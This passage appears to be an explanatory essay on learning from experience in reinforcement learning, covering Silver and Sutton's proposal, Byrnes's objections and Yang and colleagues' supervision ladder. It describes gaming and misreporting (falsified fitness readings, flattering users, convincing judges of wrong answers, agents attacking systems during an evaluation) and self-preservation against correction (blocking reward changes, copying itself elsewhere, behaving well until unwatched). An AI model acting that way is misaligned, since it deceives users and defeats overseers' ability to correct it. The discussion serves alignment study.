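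In a simplified version, the reward is the number of steps in thousands plus the hours of sleep. A plan with early runs produces 12,000 steps and 5.5 hours of sleep, for a reward of 17.5. A gentler plan produces 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, for a reward of 16, so the system recommends the early runs. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network doubles the weight on sleep. The early runs now score 23 and the gentler plan 24, so the system recommends the gentler plan. That one complaint changes the reward for every later day. Silver and Sutton hope a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of learning in this way.

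Taking rewards from the environment would reduce the need for raters. For example, a watch can record sleep without one. Silver and Sutton sketch this as one approach that "may" make AI systems steerable, but they report no experiment that tests it.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who proposed giving AI systems human-like social drives, agrees that powerful systems will learn mainly from experience but disagrees that the sketch would make them safe. In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the system would find ways to raise its reward that its designers never wanted. For instance, a boat in the video game Coast Runners collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. A sufficiently powerful fitness system might force its user to exercise forever.

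Byrnes mainly objects to the claim that user feedback would correct this. He imagines a reward with 100 adjustable weights on different measurements. If every setting leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help.

This could happen in the fitness example if the system can send false readings to the app, reporting 20,000 steps and 9 hours of sleep every day. Both readings are higher than either honest plan would produce, so the false ones earn more reward whatever positive weights the network puts on steps and sleep. The user may notice that they aren't getting fitter and complain, but changing these two weights can't make honest advice score higher. The network would need a signal that the system can't falsify. The user's satisfaction could be used, but rewarding it would give the system a reason to flatter the user or hide bad news.

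Byrnes also expects the system's goals to differ from its reward. In the systems he considers, a learned estimate of future reward guides planning, and the true reward corrects that estimate only afterwards. He compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. Some people with addictions also take medicine that blocks the reward. A system might likewise prevent its rewards from changing its present goals. If it did so by copying itself to another computer, a later correction would come too late.

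At present, developers notice bad behaviour, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, then fail suddenly when a system can foresee the corrections and plan around them. Such a system might behave well only until it had a chance to misbehave.

In a partial answer, one commenter on his post suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems, and that the same solutions would then help with alignment. Byrnes replies that companies would probably soon correct the dishonesty of early-2025 models by ordinary means, but that this would not solve the later problem. Even his expectation of a quick fix now looks optimistic. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in an August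 report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked.

Another possible answer is that today's systems begin as language models, which pick up much of their decent behaviour from human writing. Byrnes accepts this as some evidence in favour of current models. His argument concerns systems that get nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning, so it applies less to a pretrained model given a little reinforcement learning. But the reward-seeking model that Qi and colleagues trained was also pretrained, and it still attacked simulated systems to satisfy a grader.

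Developers could also reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this might reduce the danger. But doing so would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider one of the main benefits of learning from experience.

Byrnes supports his claim that every available reward would be dangerous with examples, not a proof. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, since in his view human brains also learn by reinforcement and some people are kind. But his objection doesn't depend on every available reward being dangerous. User feedback can correct only the failures that users notice and recognise as failures, so the limits of human raters also apply when people judge the results and adjust the reward.

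### Two ways to need people less

Yang and colleagues separate two questions that the phrase "learning from experience" combines: where the reward comes from and who supplies the tasks and environments. A theorem prover may get its rewards from a proof checker while working through theorems that people chose. Another system may invent its own problems and have a model trained on human preferences grade the answers.

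They combine the two questions in a ladder with five levels:

| Level | What people still supply | What becomes automatic |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer or judgement for each example | At most, scoring against that answer |
| L1 | The standards for a reusable judge, and the tasks | Judging each new output |
| L2 | Most tasks and environments | Rewards from confidence, stored references or results |
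| L3 | Broad goals, limits and starting conditions | Creating or finding tasks and environments as well |
| L4 | Intent, safety limits and independent checks | The whole loop, with its parts adapting to each other |

Standard RLHF covers L0 and L1, because people make the comparisons and the reward model reuses them. None of the reviewed systems fully reaches L4.

The ladder measures how little a system depends on people during training, and Yang and colleagues say that it doesn't measure ability or alignment. L2, for example, includes both proof checkers and the confidence rewards that eventually made models worse, so knowing a system's level doesn't help a developer much in deciding whether to trust its reward.

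The source of tasks matters for premise 4, because it determines which cases the system learns from. In one common approach, a model that invents problems receives

p(1 − p)

where p is the share of attempts that solve the problem. This is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed, 0.09 when nine in ten do, and zero when all or none do. The rule favours problems at the edge of the system's ability.

Such a rule might have helped the CoinRun agent. If the generator could move the coin, it would get more reward for levels that the agent solved only sometimes, and on those levels the agent would learn that running to the right was not enough. This would work only because the reward for reaching the coin was correct. If the reward is wrong, as with the median tests, a generator that uses the same tests will never count the faulty program as a failure.

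### Does the reward keep its meaning?

Yang and colleagues want developers to test the reward separately from the system that learns from it, which they call feedback fidelity. Developers would keep some checks out of training and compare their results with the reward as training continues.

A hidden set of tests for the median program could include lists of even length. Suppose the pass rate on the training tests rises from 50 to 95 per cent, while the pass rate on the hidden tests rises from 45 to 60 and then falls to 50. The reward was a useful guide at first and then stopped being one. This gap is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the program might be exploiting the training tests or the hidden tests might be harder.

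A reward that passes such a comparison before training may still fail later. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing judges on outputs from a policy trained against them. They say that certifying that a judge will stay reliable during such training is an open problem. Using a different judge for the final test is sensible but may not be enough. They cite work in which a policy learned to make wrong answers more convincing to one AI judge, and the same answers also misled judges from other model families.

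Checks that don't depend on a model's judgment are harder to mislead in this way. In another system they describe, a model that checked answers learned from its own majority votes, so its errors could build up until it approved everything. The developers limited this risk by comparing its verdicts with rule-based results where those existed. Developers can't do this for tasks without rule-based results, where they most need a substitute for the rater.

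Yang and colleagues conclude that human intent remains when supervision is reduced, but moves into the starting data, goals, tools, environments and outside checks. This is a persuasive account of where people's choices enter. But a rater who looks at the finished program can object to something that nobody thought to include in a test suite written before training.

### What can be measured and what is wanted

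A measurement is a good reward only if the actions that improve it also produce what people want. A heating system rewarded only for low energy use would turn the heating off. Developers can fix this by adding a penalty for cold rooms, because warmth at a low cost is most of what people want from heating. Silver and Sutton count data-centre cooling, a similar task, among the earlier successes of reinforcement learning.

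Care is harder to measure. A robot that looks after a man recovering from a hip operation might earn a reward for every minute that he is calm. He needs two 15-minute walks a day, and they hurt. If only the walks upset him, he is calm for 450 minutes of an eight-hour day with them and 480 minutes without them, so the robot learns to leave him in his chair, though it could also keep him calm by sedating him.

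Adding a reward for walking could make the robot push a patient to walk when he is ill. His reports of pain and tiredness would help, and Silver and Sutton would count them as grounded feedback. But some patients can't give reliable reports, and a robot that is with a patient all day can influence what he reports. A nurse visiting for five minutes would probably see that he was losing the ability to walk. Here the rater's judgement reflects more of what people want than the measurement does, so replacing the rater makes the feedback worse.

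Rewarding a laboratory system for published results would bring back human prejudgement. Publication is a real event in the world, but it depends on whether editors and reviewers find a result convincing. Suppose the system tests 1,000 compounds, of which 10 work. Its test detects 80 per cent of the compounds that work and wrongly approves 5 per cent of those that don't. That gives 8 true discoveries and about 50 false ones, so if journals accept them all, 86 per cent of the publications are wrong. The system would also earn more reward, on average, by testing more useless compounds.

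Developers could instead reward results that a second, independent laboratory reproduces with the same test. On average, about 6.4 true discoveries and 2.5 false ones would survive, which reduces the share of false results to 28 per cent. This is a large improvement, and nobody has to judge the chemistry. The improvement depends on the system having no influence over the second laboratory, and on the two laboratories' errors being independent. If an impurity in the shared supply of compounds causes the false results, both laboratories will get them.

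Some consequences arrive too late to serve as rewards. Suppose a robot rewires a house, and a loose joint behind the wall starts a fire eight years later. On the day the robot finishes, the lights work and every measurement is good. If training discounts future rewards by 0.1 per cent a day, the fire counts only about 5 per cent as much as it would have on the first day. Developers could stop discounting, but they would still have to wait eight years for the fire to affect training, and by then the robot may have wired thousands of other houses the same way.

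They could get the evidence sooner by heating and cooling sample joints in a laboratory until the weak ones fail, then rewarding the robot for making joints like those that survived. A camera could also record each joint before the wall is closed, so that an electrician can inspect some of them. Both methods work for loose joints because electricians already know that loose joints cause fires. If the robot invents a new kind of joint, people may not know which test to run.
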